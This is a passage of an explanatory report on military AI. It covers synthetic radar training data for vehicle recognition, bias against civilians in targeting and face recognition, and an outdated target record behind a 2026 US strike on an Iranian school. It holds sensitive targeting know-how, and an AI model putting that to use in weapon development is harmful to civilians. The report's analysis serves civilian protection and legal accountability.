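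Many of the errors were between similar vehicles. The networks labelled 20.4% of the T-72 images as the T-62, another Soviet tank. Counting the two tanks as one class raised accuracy to 92.14%. That figure is more relevant for a soldier who only needs to know that a tank is ahead.

Networks trained on measured MSTAR images often score above 95% on the same test, so training on simulated images alone still more than doubles the error rate. Camus and colleagues report similar results on a second measured dataset, with different vehicles and a different radar. They had never seen this dataset when they produced their simulated images. They give no figures, but a blind test is stronger evidence than another result on MSTAR, because researchers have tuned their methods to MSTAR for decades.

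### The ground under the vehicle

A second study from the team, *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026), examines Salsa's speed and then uses that speed to investigate the ground. With one ray per square millimetre, Salsa took about seven hours to produce the 21,600 images on a single consumer graphics card. With one ray per square centimetre, it took about seven minutes, with no loss of accuracy on MSTAR. Accuracy fell to 79.5% when the rays were 10 cm apart and to 41.55% at about 30 cm, presumably because the rays missed much of the vehicle's detail.

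The researchers then regenerated the dataset repeatedly, changing only the ground. They trained three networks on each version and averaged the networks' accuracy on the measured images. Some of the results follow.

| Simulated ground | Accuracy on measured images |
|---|---|
| No echoes between vehicle and ground | 77.93% |
| Perfectly flat | 79.43% |
| Gently undulating | 82.34% |
| Smooth, like tarmac | 84.47% |
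| Extremely rough | 85.93% |
| Moderately rough bare soil | 86.42% |

Leaving out the echoes between vehicle and ground lowered performance by up to 8.5 percentage points, a larger effect than the choice between the two simulators. Modeling the ground as perfectly flat was almost as bad, because a flat surface acts like a mirror and produces echoes that are too strong and too narrow. The moisture of the simulated soil made little difference.

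The 86.42% is slightly optimistic because the researchers needed the measured test images to find out which ground worked best, and a military preparing for a new theatre could not do this. To avoid having to pick one ground, the researchers had the program choose one of the nine rough surfaces at random each time it used an image in training. Networks trained this way averaged 86.5%, as good as with the best single surface, and five of them voting together reached 87%. The team had produced 30 ground variants of every image, 648,000 images in all, in less than four hours.

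It is still unclear whether these networks can cope with varied ground in real conditions. As far as the researchers know, MSTAR's vehicles all stood on one field, so testing other surfaces required simulated images. In these simulations, networks trained on a single surface lost 3.67 points on average when the surface changed, while networks trained on varied surfaces averaged 93.59%. However, Salsa produced both the training and the test images, so the comparison would not reveal an error shared by all its simulated surfaces.

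### Generated images

Generative models learn from existing images to produce new ones that resemble them, without needing to model the physics. Deng describes three main types. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which classifies images as real or generated. Each improves in response to the other until the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two. A variational autoencoder learns to compress images into a few numbers and rebuild them. A diffusion model learns to remove noise, so it can generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. According to Deng, diffusion models have largely displaced GANs.

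Even perfect training would only make the generated images match the collection used to train the generator. If 90% of the measured images are oblique views, about 90% of the generated ones will be too. A developer can ask for more vertical views, but the generator has to base them on the few in its training data. A generator trained on web photographs may be able to add snow to a picture of a tank, but that does not mean it can reproduce how snow changes a radar echo.

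For radar, researchers have mainly used generative models to refine simulated images by adding the texture of measured ones. In Camus and colleagues' summary of the results, an early refining network led to only 55% accuracy on measured images, while two studies with GANs, one of them by members of the French team, reached almost 95%. But the GANs needed measured images to learn from, and the French study found that its GAN could not refine types of vehicle it had not seen in training, which are the types that most need synthetic data.

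Generated data can also inherit the faults of the original data, as Mantellassi, in *Governance Implications of Synthetic Data in the Context of International Security*, a UNIDIR seminar report, warns. One risk is model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier versions gradually lose touch with the original data. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose 1 image in 100 shows a rare vehicle, and a generator that has learned these frequencies exactly produces 100 new images. The chance that none of them shows the rare vehicle is

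$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$$

A second generator trained only on those images could not reproduce the vehicle. If each generator learns only from the previous generator's 100 images, the vehicle has a 99% chance of eventually disappearing from the images. Adding fresh measured images in each round prevents this.

Mantellassi also suggests that allies that cannot exchange secret images might exchange synthetic ones and develop systems together. This would ease one cause of the shortage, but the risk of revealing secrets depends on how the images were made. Deng notes that diffusion models protect privacy less well than GANs, and links this to the higher quality of their images. A generator trained on secret photographs might therefore reveal some of them. Simulated images based on public 3D models carry much less risk.

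### Augmentation and domain randomisation

Augmentation takes even fewer resources. The program alters a labelled image in a way that should not affect the label, such as shifting the vehicle a few pixels, darkening the picture or adding noise, and trains on the altered copy as well. The method fails when the change produces an image that could not occur. Rotating a photograph taken from directly overhead gives a realistic view of the vehicle on another heading, but this doesn't work for a radar image, because the shadow must point away from the radar and the bright spots change as a vehicle turns. Augmentation also cannot turn a side view into a view from above.

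For classes with few examples, Deng mentions a technique called SMOTE, which creates a new example between two existing ones from the same class. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are lists of measurements and $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, the new example is

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + u\,(x_j - x_i)$$

Interpolating between real examples can work for records, because values halfway between two lorries' lengths and weights describe a believable lorry. Interpolating between two images superimposes them, like a double exposure. Adding examples of a rare class also changes the class frequencies in the training data, so developers have to correct the model's probabilities for prior shift.

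Domain randomisation applies a similar idea to the simulated scene itself. The developer doesn't try to match one real scene, but varies the simulation so widely that real scenes should fall somewhere within its range. Let $s$ stand for the settings of the simulator, such as noise, resolution and ground, and let $r(s)$ be the distribution from which the program draws them. Training looks for the model weights $\theta$ with the lowest average loss $L_\theta$ over all these settings:

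$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{s \sim r}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{sim}(s)}\big[L_\theta(x,y)\big]$$

Both French studies used this method, randomly changing the resolution, background level, sensor noise and vehicle position in every image on each pass through the dataset. The 2026 study made 300 passes, so each network trained on about 6.5 million different images, more than the 4.3 million in the counting example. But the extra variety was all in the sensor, the background and the position, and there was still only one 3D model of each vehicle type.

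If the range of settings is too narrow, it excludes the real scene, but if it is very wide, much of the training goes to scenes that never occur, which may reduce accuracy on common ones. The random ground surfaces did not cause that loss, but there were only nine of them.

### Pretraining and learning from a few images

Developers who have only a few measured images of a new vehicle can use them to fine-tune a pretrained network. Zhou and colleagues point out that many radar systems start from networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, although photographs lack the bright points and speckle of radar images. Such a network learns faster and needs fewer examples, but its learned features may not suit a new sensor or vehicle. Simulated radar images are a closer match, and researchers showed in 2017 that pretraining on them can help.

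Few-shot learning methods learn a class from a handful of labelled examples. In *Multi-Level Heterogeneous Knowledge Transfer Network on Forward Scattering Center Model*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how accuracy depends on the number of examples. They used three MSTAR vehicles, the BMP-2, the BTR-70 and the T-72, so guessing would give 33% accuracy. They trained one network only on randomly chosen measured images, and their own system on measured images plus 360 simulated descriptions of each vehicle.

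| Measured images per vehicle type | Measured images only | With simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8% | 50.2% |
| 5 | 49.2% | 52.3% |
| 10 | 77.8% | 85.7% |
| 20 | 80.6% | 87.7% |
| 40 | 89.8% | 91.6% |
| 100 | 96.8% | 97.7% |
| All (about 233) | 100% | 100% |

With ten measured images per type, the simulated data helped about as much as 20 more measured images would have. They helped less with one or five measured images, which were too few to build on, and with 100, which left little room for improvement.

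The simulated descriptions list the vehicle's main reflecting points, with their positions, strengths and lengths. They contain no background or noise that a network could mistake for part of the vehicle, but simply adding them to the training lowered accuracy with ten images from 77.8% to 75.6%. They helped only after Zhao and colleagues added three components. The first discards features that don't help identify the vehicle. The second groups simulated and measured examples of the same type together and separates different types. The third passes on to the network which types look alike in the simulated data. Each component alone raised accuracy to between 80% and 83%, and all three together raised it to 85.7%.

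The researchers also tried eight existing methods for transferring knowledge from simulated to measured data. With ten measured images, six did worse than a network trained without the simulated data, and three of those six scored below 45%. Deng warns that too much synthetic data can degrade a system, and in this experiment the simulated examples outnumbered the measured ones by 36 to 1.

These results are probably better than a military could expect. The researchers seem to have chosen the system's settings based on its accuracy on the same test images, which would inflate the 85.7% somewhat. They also picked their ten images at random from all headings. Ten images of a newly sighted vehicle would more likely come from a single flight and show it from much the same side, so they would contain far less information.

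### Conditions nobody thought to simulate

Someone has to choose which settings a simulator can vary. Domain randomisation can widen the range of those settings, but it cannot make up for one that was left out, such as the roughness of the ground. A network trained on flat ground was seven percentage points less accurate than one trained on moderately rough soil, and the French team could measure this loss only because it had real images to test on. Its simulation still omits rotated turrets, missing fuel tanks and nearby trees. The team plans to add all of these, but it can add only the conditions it knows about. When planning a simulation, it is easy to overlook a condition like the blown-off turrets that caused problems for Maven's models.

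Measured images have an advantage here because a photograph taken in the field contains the mud, the broken headlight and the shadow of the tree whether or not anyone planned for them. But this holds only where somebody took photographs. MSTAR has real vehicles, apparently on one field, while the simulated dataset has idealised vehicles on many kinds of ground.

Simulation is useful because developers know about many of the gaps in their data and can fill them quickly. They know which angles and seasons are missing from their collection, and they can generate another 21,600 images in seven minutes. Deng gives the example of people climbing onto their roofs to escape a flood. Real pictures of this are rare, but anyone planning a rescue system would think of it, and a simulator can produce as many as the developer wants. He also describes a US Army experiment in which a classifier trained on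 images taken from the ground did worst on views from directly overhead. Developers who find a weakness like this can generate overhead images to correct it.

A hypothetical recogniser shows how much this can achieve. Suppose 75% of the cases it meets resemble its training data, and it is wrong on 5% of them. Another 20% fall into gaps that the developers know about, and 5% into gaps that nobody has thought of. It is wrong on half of the cases in both kinds of gap. Its overall error is

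$$0.75 \times 5\% + 0.20 \times 50\% + 0.05 \times 50\% = 16.25\%$$

If simulated training data cut the error in the known gaps from 50% to 15%, the overall error would fall to 9.25%, a large improvement for a few hours of computing. But a test set limited to conditions the developers know about would show an error of 7.1%, because it leaves out the 5% of cases that nobody has thought of. Those cases would now cause more than a quarter of all errors.

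Camus and colleagues suggest that real images of a target may be more useful for adjusting the simulator and testing the finished model than for training the model. A developer with only 50 real images of a vehicle would then keep most of them for testing, where they might reveal a condition missing from the simulator.

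## People and civilian objects missing from the data

When training data lacks certain people, the extra errors fall on particular groups, such as migrant workers, hunters or wheelchair users, whereas a vehicle recogniser trained without images of snow does worse on every tank parked in snow. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in August 2025, is about gaps in data on people. It uses "bias" for an unintended tendency to favour or disfavour certain people in a way that is systemic and unfair. Other researchers use the word neutrally, as Blanchard and Bruun (2024) explain in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*. In the neutral sense, a self-driving car trained in London is biased towards London because it drives better there.

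SIPRI describes two ways bias leads to harm. A system may mistake civilians or civilian objects for lawful targets, or it may fail to detect them. The examples come from earlier literature, interviews and a workshop at which 15 experts discussed hypothetical weapons. They illustrate how a system could fail but don't measure how often real systems fail.

### Civilians taken for threats

Developers cannot observe directly whether someone is a fighter, so they rely on a proxy, a feature that is easier to observe and is supposed to indicate that the person is one. If the training data associate enemy fighters with groups of young men carrying weapons, a system may flag men who are hunting or firing into the air at a celebration. Another system might treat a prepaid phone card as a sign of enemy status, but migrant workers may use such cards heavily, as Bruun and Bo point out in their summary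 of the SIPRI report for the International Committee of the Red Cross blog.

A proxy can work well in one place and very badly in another. Suppose two regions each have 10,000 men, of whom 200 are fighters, and 90% of the fighters carry rifles. Among civilian men, 0.5% carry rifles in region A and 20% do in region B, where men hunt.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters with rifles | 180 | 180 |
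| Civilians with rifles | 49 | 1,960 |
| Precision of "rifle means fighter" | 79% | 8% |

The rule flags 90% of the fighters in each region, and fighters are equally common in both. The regions differ only in civilian custom, but more than nine in ten of the men flagged in region B are civilians.

Adding a second proxy may not help. Suppose 80% of fighters in region B use prepaid phones, compared with 10% of civilians. If civilians with rifles are no more likely than other civilians to use them, requiring both a rifle and a prepaid phone raises precision from 8% to 42%. But if the civilians with rifles are hunters in poor rural areas where 80% of people use prepaid phones, precision stays at 8%. In that case, a developer who assumed that the two signs were independent among civilians would estimate the system's precision at about five times its true value.

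Missing data can also lead systems to misidentify buildings. The workshop considered loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target. One looked for weapons stores and another for temporary command centres, both by shape, layout, architectural style and building materials. The command centre is harder to identify because an ordinary house becomes one only through its use, so the system must also interpret the people coming and going. If its training data do not cover local religious practice, it may classify a place of worship as a command centre because many people gather there. A system meant to recognise protected buildings can also fail, and Blanchard and Bruun give the example of one that treats Western architecture, such as the style of Western churches, as the model for all civilian objects.

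People with disabilities face several of these errors. A deaf man may not respond to a warning, and someone with a psychosocial disability may shout. SIPRI warns that a system with little data on such behaviour may classify it as hostile. Privacy International adds that even advanced militaries struggle to make a system distinguish a walking cane from a gun. More images of canes would probably help with that, since a cane and a gun look different in a sharp enough picture, but they would not help a system determine why a man did not respond to a warning.

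### Civilians who are not detected

A detector trained without images of people in wheelchairs may not mark them as people. An ordinary test would hardly reveal this, because if 1% of the people in the test images use wheelchairs and the detector misses all of them, its overall detection rate falls by only about one percentage point.

Some systems estimate civilian presence from indirect evidence. If a system uses phone activity, a district where few people can afford phones looks emptier than it is. War makes this worse, because a district that has lost electricity or its phone network may look almost deserted.

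The population also changes. SIPRI cites research showing that the share of people with disabilities rises from about 16% in peacetime to as much as 30% during conflict. Suppose a system detects 95% of people without disabilities and 60% of people with them. In a group of 200, it would miss about 21 people at the 16% share and 31 at the 30% share, and 24 of those 31 would have disabilities. The 60% is invented, and many disabilities do not change how a person looks from the air. But the example shows how a pre-war estimate of how well the system detects people can become less accurate during conflict, when commanders need it.

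An estimate of harm can be wrong even when the count of people is correct. Software that predicts a weapon's effects may underestimate injuries to children and pregnant women if it uses the male body as its standard.

### Why combatant status is a harder label than vehicle type

Whether a person is a lawful target often depends on facts that no image contains. By contrast, the label "T-72 tank" means the same thing in every country. Snow, angle and equipment change how the tank looks, but an expert with a clear view can usually identify it, and two experts will usually agree.

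In a war between states, the law distinguishes combatants from civilians mainly by status, which uniforms often make visible. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. In a war against an armed group, combatant status does not formally exist. A person becomes a lawful target by taking a direct part in hostilities or by performing functions that indicate membership of the group. The label therefore depends on what the person does, over a period that a short video may not cover.

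The label also undergoes concept shift between regions, as in the rifle example, because the same behaviour can have different meanings in different places.

A person's status can change within seconds, as when a fighter surrenders and becomes protected. Workshop participants discussed a munition that would hold fire if it detected arms raised above the head, and several objected that gestures of surrender vary between cultures. Surrender is also rare, so datasets contain few examples of any such gesture.

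Labels for past cases are also doubtful. Blanchard and Bruun refer to research about the assumption that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets. If analysts made that assumption and developers use the analysts' decisions as training labels, the system learns the assumption. If the test labels come from the same analysts, the system gets a high score for repeating it.

### Measured differences between groups

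Militaries publish almost no error rates for different groups of people. The best civilian figures come from face recognition, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests continually. In a one-to-many search, an algorithm compares a photograph of a person with a gallery of photographs of known people and scores each pair for similarity. A false alarm occurs when the person is not in the gallery but someone else's photograph scores above a set threshold.

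NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test with a gallery of 727,975 border-crossing photographs of about 350,000 adults born in Eastern Europe, West Africa, South Asia or East Asia. In one highlighted result, the false alarm rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and in another it was about 19 times as high for West African women. In a third, the rate was no more than three times that for Eastern European women, so such large differences are not inevitable.

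NIST warns that these figures depend on the gallery, which contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. A larger group offers more chances of a false match. If false matches occur mainly within a group and increase in proportion to its size, a gallery with equal groups would reduce the ratio of 200 for East Asian women to about 60 and raise the ratio of 19 for West African women to about 50.

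One-to-one comparisons avoid this complication. *Face Recognition*, a talk by a NIST researcher (Grother, 2026), reports results for one algorithm whose threshold was set to produce 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons overall. Among men aged 20 to 35, the false match rate ranged from 1 in 24,000 for pairs from one Eastern European country to about 1 in 1,550 for pairs from one West African country.

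For an algorithm that searches by making $N$ separate comparisons, each with a false match rate FMR, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1 - \text{FMR})^N$$

Suppose a checkpoint compares a young man who is not on a watch list with 1,000 men on the list who share his country and age group. The chance of a false alarm is about 4% at the Eastern European rate and 48% at the West African rate. This calculation does not fit every search algorithm, but a wartime watch list may well consist mostly of men of similar age from one region, which is the hardest case. The operator can raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the system will then miss more of the people on the list.

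According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, one cause of unequal false match rates is that a group is under-represented in the training images. Failures to match two photographs of the same person depend more on image quality. They become more common when, for example, a camera under-exposes dark skin or nobody adjusts it for a very tall or short person. Better training data would help with unequal false match rates, and better photography would help with failed matches. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) found that false match rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while rates of failed matches often differed by factors below 3.

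The same mechanism probably applies to military systems. Most systems apply one threshold to everyone, so if similarity scores run higher for one group, that group gets more false alarms. An average over all groups hides this, just as an average over viewing angles hid the vehicle recogniser's weakness on vertical images.

The size of the differences in the gallery test does not carry over to drones, because the searches used good frontal photographs, like those on visas, while a drone may see a small, blurred face from above. Grother shows that both kinds of error increase as the head turns, and that a face only 32 by 24 pixels can get a high similarity score with a stranger's. Current algorithms do tolerate difficult views. In 2026, Grother used ten of them to search for his own 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people, and they ranked it first even for a photograph in full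 profile. But this test involved only one man, and he was in the gallery, so it did not measure false alarms.

A correct face recognition match identifies a person but does not establish whether that person is a lawful target. Face recognition tests also do not measure whether a system can detect that a person is present. Pedestrian detection for cars is closer to that task, but car cameras record people from street level, so even excellent results would not show that a drone can detect a wheelchair user from overhead.

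Human checking may be least reliable where the military needs it most. Grother describes software as far better than people at recognising strangers, especially when people are tired, rushed or looking at faces from an unfamiliar population. All three conditions may apply to a soldier checking matches in a foreign country.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three principles of international humanitarian law apply to the errors that bias causes, although no rule mentions bias. Distinction requires forces to attack only combatants, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires constant care to spare civilians, including doing everything feasible to verify targets and minimise incidental harm.

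When a system misidentifies a hunter as a fighter, this is mainly a problem of distinction and verification. If it fails to count people in wheelchairs, the commander may underestimate the harm and approve a disproportionate attack. An autonomous weapon can turn a misidentification directly into a strike, whereas with a decision-support system someone must first act on the mistake. If users act on a flawed recommendation without considering bias or checking further, SIPRI regards this as a breach of the duty of precaution, not of distinction.

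An error is not automatically a violation, because commanders are legally judged by what was reasonable to expect at the time. In SIPRI's analysis, the outcome depends largely on whether someone could or should have foreseen the bias.

Bruun and Bo write that measures against bias may be a legal obligation as well as good practice, because the duty of precaution requires positive action and covers planning as well as the moment of attack. Negligence can be enough to breach this duty, even without intent to harm. If developers could have foreseen that their data left out part of the population, and could feasibly have corrected this, failing to do so may itself be a breach. SIPRI gives the example of relying only on data from Western media outlets.

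Their "may" is appropriate because the treaty text addresses those who plan or decide on an attack, and a contractor who chose training images three years earlier is not obviously one of them. SIPRI says only that the duty "arguably" extends to design, and that states disagree about what due diligence requires. Some of the experts it consulted think the law gives armed forces broad discretion in deciding what a target looks like. Others object that a general profile cannot replace an assessment of the individual person or object. Even broad discretion would not cover an unreasonable criterion that causes foreseeable and systematic errors.

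The argument is strongest when a test has already measured the error. A commander who knows that a system misses half of all wheelchair users cannot treat its count of civilians as complete. The "should have foreseen" standard removes much of the advantage a state could gain by not testing and then saying it did not know, at least for groups as obvious as wheelchair users. It offers less protection to people whose customs outsiders are unlikely to know.

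Another rule prohibits adverse distinction, meaning discrimination on grounds such as race, religion or sex. It clearly protects prisoners and others in a party's power, but lawyers have not settled whether it also governs targeting. If it does, using a system that consistently overlooks a minority when counting civilians could violate the rule, even if the total harm was proportionate.

### The objections from surveillance and from contested labels

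The obvious remedy, collecting data that represent the local population, requires someone to record how local people dress, move, worship and use their phones. SIPRI acknowledges this and reports that some of its experts warned that collecting context-specific data involves surveillance.

Privacy International goes further, objecting that few legal limits apply to this collection because data protection laws often exempt defence and national security, and the European Union's AI Act has a similar exclusion. It also rejects the assumption that more data makes a system more accurate, because large datasets can reproduce noise and bias. It cites reporting on an Israeli system in Gaza as a sign that giving a targeting tool more data may produce many more targets instead of more precise ones. Data that an army collects to protect a minority could also help the army, or a later government, find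 that minority.

This objection is stronger for some of the missing data than for others. Developers can photograph volunteers with wheelchairs or canes, or simulate such images, without watching anyone in a war zone. They can learn about hunting seasons and religious festivals from people who know the region. The objection is much stronger for phone records, social contacts and daily movements, which threaten privacy most. Developers would need these data to infer whether someone belongs to an armed group, and that label would be the least reliable.

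Even with complete surveillance, two legal advisers could disagree about whether to label a mechanic who repairs lorries for an armed group as a member of it. Suppose two teams of advisers label the same 1,000 people and disagree about 100 of them. A system that reproduces the first team's labels perfectly is only 90% accurate by the second team's standard. More data can make the system follow one standard more consistently, but cannot show which standard is right.

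Developers may not know where a system will operate. SIPRI notes that many military systems are based on general-purpose models from private companies, which can hardly anticipate the customs of every place where an army might use their models.

### Confining use to military objects away from civilians

Another response is to restrict how the system is used. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted favoured limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as a weapons store. This limit would rule out attacks on people and on objects that are lawful targets only because of their use, location or purpose. Most of the experts also thought such weapons should not be used in populated areas. Bruun and Bo describe the low-risk case as an attack on clearly identifiable military objects where there are no civilians.

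This restriction avoids the hardest problem, which is judging a person's status from behaviour. It also removes the main reason for collecting intimate data on the population. Better data cannot settle a contested label, so the restriction is better justified than any promise to improve the dataset.

The restriction has drawbacks and gaps, though. An army fighting opponents without uniforms in a city could not use these weapons in many of the situations where it might want them most. The recogniser would still make ordinary errors, such as mistaking a civilian lorry for a military one in snow. Somebody must also establish that an area has no civilians. If they rely on a detector that misses wheelchair users, or on a map of phone activity, the restriction depends on the data it was supposed to make less important.

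The proposal also does not cover decision-support systems, which may still recommend people and houses as targets. SIPRI recommends that users of these systems check each recommendation against other sources and have enough time to do so. The other sources must be independent, because an analyst who confirms a "command centre" using the same phone records as the system will repeat the system's mistake.

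## Target records that go out of date

A second source also helps little if it describes a place as it was ten years ago. Identification systems for buildings and other fixed sites rely heavily on stored records that each link a location to a label such as "naval facility". A record that was correct when an analyst made it can be wrong by the time a planner uses it, because the site has changed.

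A target record can be out of date even when the image classifier works well. The classifier would label a new photograph of the building "school", but nobody gives it one, or nobody compares its output with the record. A recogniser that fails on tanks in snow has a different problem, because the images have changed and the model can no longer classify them correctly. If the system's input is a location, an out-of-date record is a case of concept shift, since the coordinates stay the same while the correct label changes. More training images would not correct the record, so somebody has to look at the site again.

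Suppose 1% of the fixed sites on a list change use each year. If nobody updates the records, the share still correct after $t$ years is $0.99^t$, or about 90% after ten years. A list of 1,000 ten-year-old records would contain about 96 wrong ones, and nobody could tell from the labels which they were. The real rate must vary a lot between sites. An underground missile base is unlikely to become anything else, but an armed force may easily hand over a spare building on the edge of a town.

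### From naval base to school

American missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Satellite images from 2013 show the building inside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Barnes, Schmitt and colleagues report in the New York Times article *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* that a fence separated it from the base by 2016. Watchtowers had once stood nearby, but later images show three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the wall between the school and the base to 2015 and notes a play area visible on Google Earth from 2017. The school's exact opening date is unclear.

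An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and wrote a remark about them in 2019. According to *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, the analyst used a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, and the remark never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several more times in the following years, but nobody updated the database.

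The same report cites a New York Times finding that targeting staff used seven-year-old images. If so, the images dated from about 2019, when the sports field and painted walls were already there. Even those images should have raised doubts about the label, so the label was probably older than the images.

The official database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and often depends on manual updates. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, called it "unable to meet current needs". Its replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), is meant to automate more of the work but is years behind schedule. The military now uses both, but MIDB is still the authoritative source under a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026, after the strike.

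Each site in the target database has a number and an agency responsible for keeping its record up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Post that the agency responsible for Minab was probably either the intelligence staff of US Central Command (Centcom), which ran the American campaign, or the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Iran's navy had not been a priority for the DIA, which concentrated on China, North Korea and Iran's missiles.

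Old records are common in places where a military does not expect to fight. In the mid-2010s, some American target data for Syria were 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, analysts began to update several thousand outdated targets there, and updating the critical ones alone took more than a year. The problem predates modern AI. In 1999 the CIA used outdated maps to identify a target it thought was a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

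### A thousand targets in a few days

In late February 2026 the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a second Bloomberg report, describes how this compressed target selection. Preparing a list of proposed targets had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, but the Maven Smart System cut much of that work to minutes. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old IRGC label, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

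Analysts could not update every record in time. Aydogan (2026), in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, relays a CNN report that analysts updated records of mobile and more threatening targets before those of fixed sites. Much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. Both the MIDB and MARS databases contained warnings that records needed checking before use, but commanders set these aside for what two of CNN's sources called "expediency".

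Updating the records of mobile targets first makes sense for protecting one's own forces, but much less for protecting civilians. An attack based on an outdated record of a missile launcher may well hit empty ground, while one based on an outdated record of a building hits whoever uses the building now. The Minab site was apparently considered too unimportant to check before the war, even though it was struck on the first day.

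The site also went through reviews that normally involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders. Confidence in its military label stayed high throughout, according to The New Indian Express's summary of Bloomberg's findings. More reviewers add little protection if they all start from the same record. If five reviewers each caught 80% of wrong records and their mistakes were independent, only about one wrong record in 3,000 would get past all five. But all five will miss an error that isn't visible in the record if none of them looks elsewhere.

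Civilian-harm specialists map the civilian surroundings of a proposed target, so they might have looked beyond the target record. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts had reduced Centcom's team of these specialists from ten people to one, and none reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Bloomberg's sources do not establish that a review would have exposed the mistake.

Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds as parents hurried to collect their children. Death tolls differ by source. The table draws on the Post, the second Bloomberg report, Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*.

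| Origin of the figure | Total killed | Children killed |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as cited in March | at least 175 | no exact figure |
| Iranian state media, as cited in July | 182 | 168 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | more than 150 | no figure in the news report |
| Bloomberg, September | more than 150 | at least 123 |

Some of the confusion may come from the number 168. In March, Livingstone cited UN and Iranian officials in reporting that at least 168 people were killed in total, but state media later reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

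### Competing accounts of the cause

The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. An Air Force general from outside Centcom led it and submitted the results in April. Centcom then kept them under review. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months. On 22 November, 72news.ru (2026), citing The Atlantic, reported that the government had still not said what caused the strike.

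Cohen adds that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace that review. Everything known about the inquiry's findings therefore comes from anonymous sources, whose accounts outsiders can't check against the report.

These accounts agree that the target data were out of date, but differ on the role of AI. In March, officials told the New York Times that the strike was probably the result of human error rather than new technology. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion for Semafor. His sources blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite images for missing the changes or failing to enter them in the database.

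Six months later, sources directly involved in the inquiry also told Bloomberg that the intelligence was old, but they said that some Centcom personnel had relied too much on Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent information. It is unclear why they expected this. A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the mistake.

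The accounts can be reconciled. People mislabelled the site and failed to correct the label, probably long before Maven existed. Maven then helped to put the site on the first day's list quickly, and some of its users apparently treated it as a safeguard that its maker had not promised. Palantir could be right about its contract even if the Pentagon had no working check. Maven's poor record at recognising vehicles was probably irrelevant, because the label came from a database, not a recognition model.

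Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than people can. That depends on what information the software checks. A program that searched the web or compared recent images might have found the school, but one that only read the old record would have repeated the error. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the function told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. A similar check might have been possible before the war if someone had requested it.

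The UN mission judged the failure more harshly, concluding that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence".

### Dates, expiry and re-verification

The simplest control is to list on every record its source and the date of the newest observation that supports its label. If a record shows only the date of its last review, a ten-year-old label can look current. The Minab building went through several reviews after 2019, and Senator Tim Kaine wrote to Hegseth in July 2026 to ask why it "continued to be revalidated" as a target. With the observation date and source, planners would have known that the label was based on evidence from before the building became a school, and whom to ask about it.

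A date only informs people, however, and commanders had already been willing to ignore warnings. Expiry goes further by removing a site from the strike list until somebody has confirmed its label with new evidence. If a share $c$ of sites changes use each year and planners can accept at most a share $\alpha$ of wrong records, the longest acceptable age is

$$t = \frac{\ln(1-\alpha)}{\ln(1-c)}$$

If 1% of records went out of date each year and the limit was 0.5%, records would expire after six months. The Minab label was about a decade out of date, so it would have expired under any plausible limit.

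An expiry rule works only if it is hard to override. According to *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, a Bulgarian account of the CNN report, the targeting system already required a senior officer's approval before staff could add a flagged site to the strike list, but officers approved the sites anyway. A stricter rule would make an officer sign for each expired record separately and give a written reason, because an officer who can waive the rule for a whole list has little reason to examine each site.

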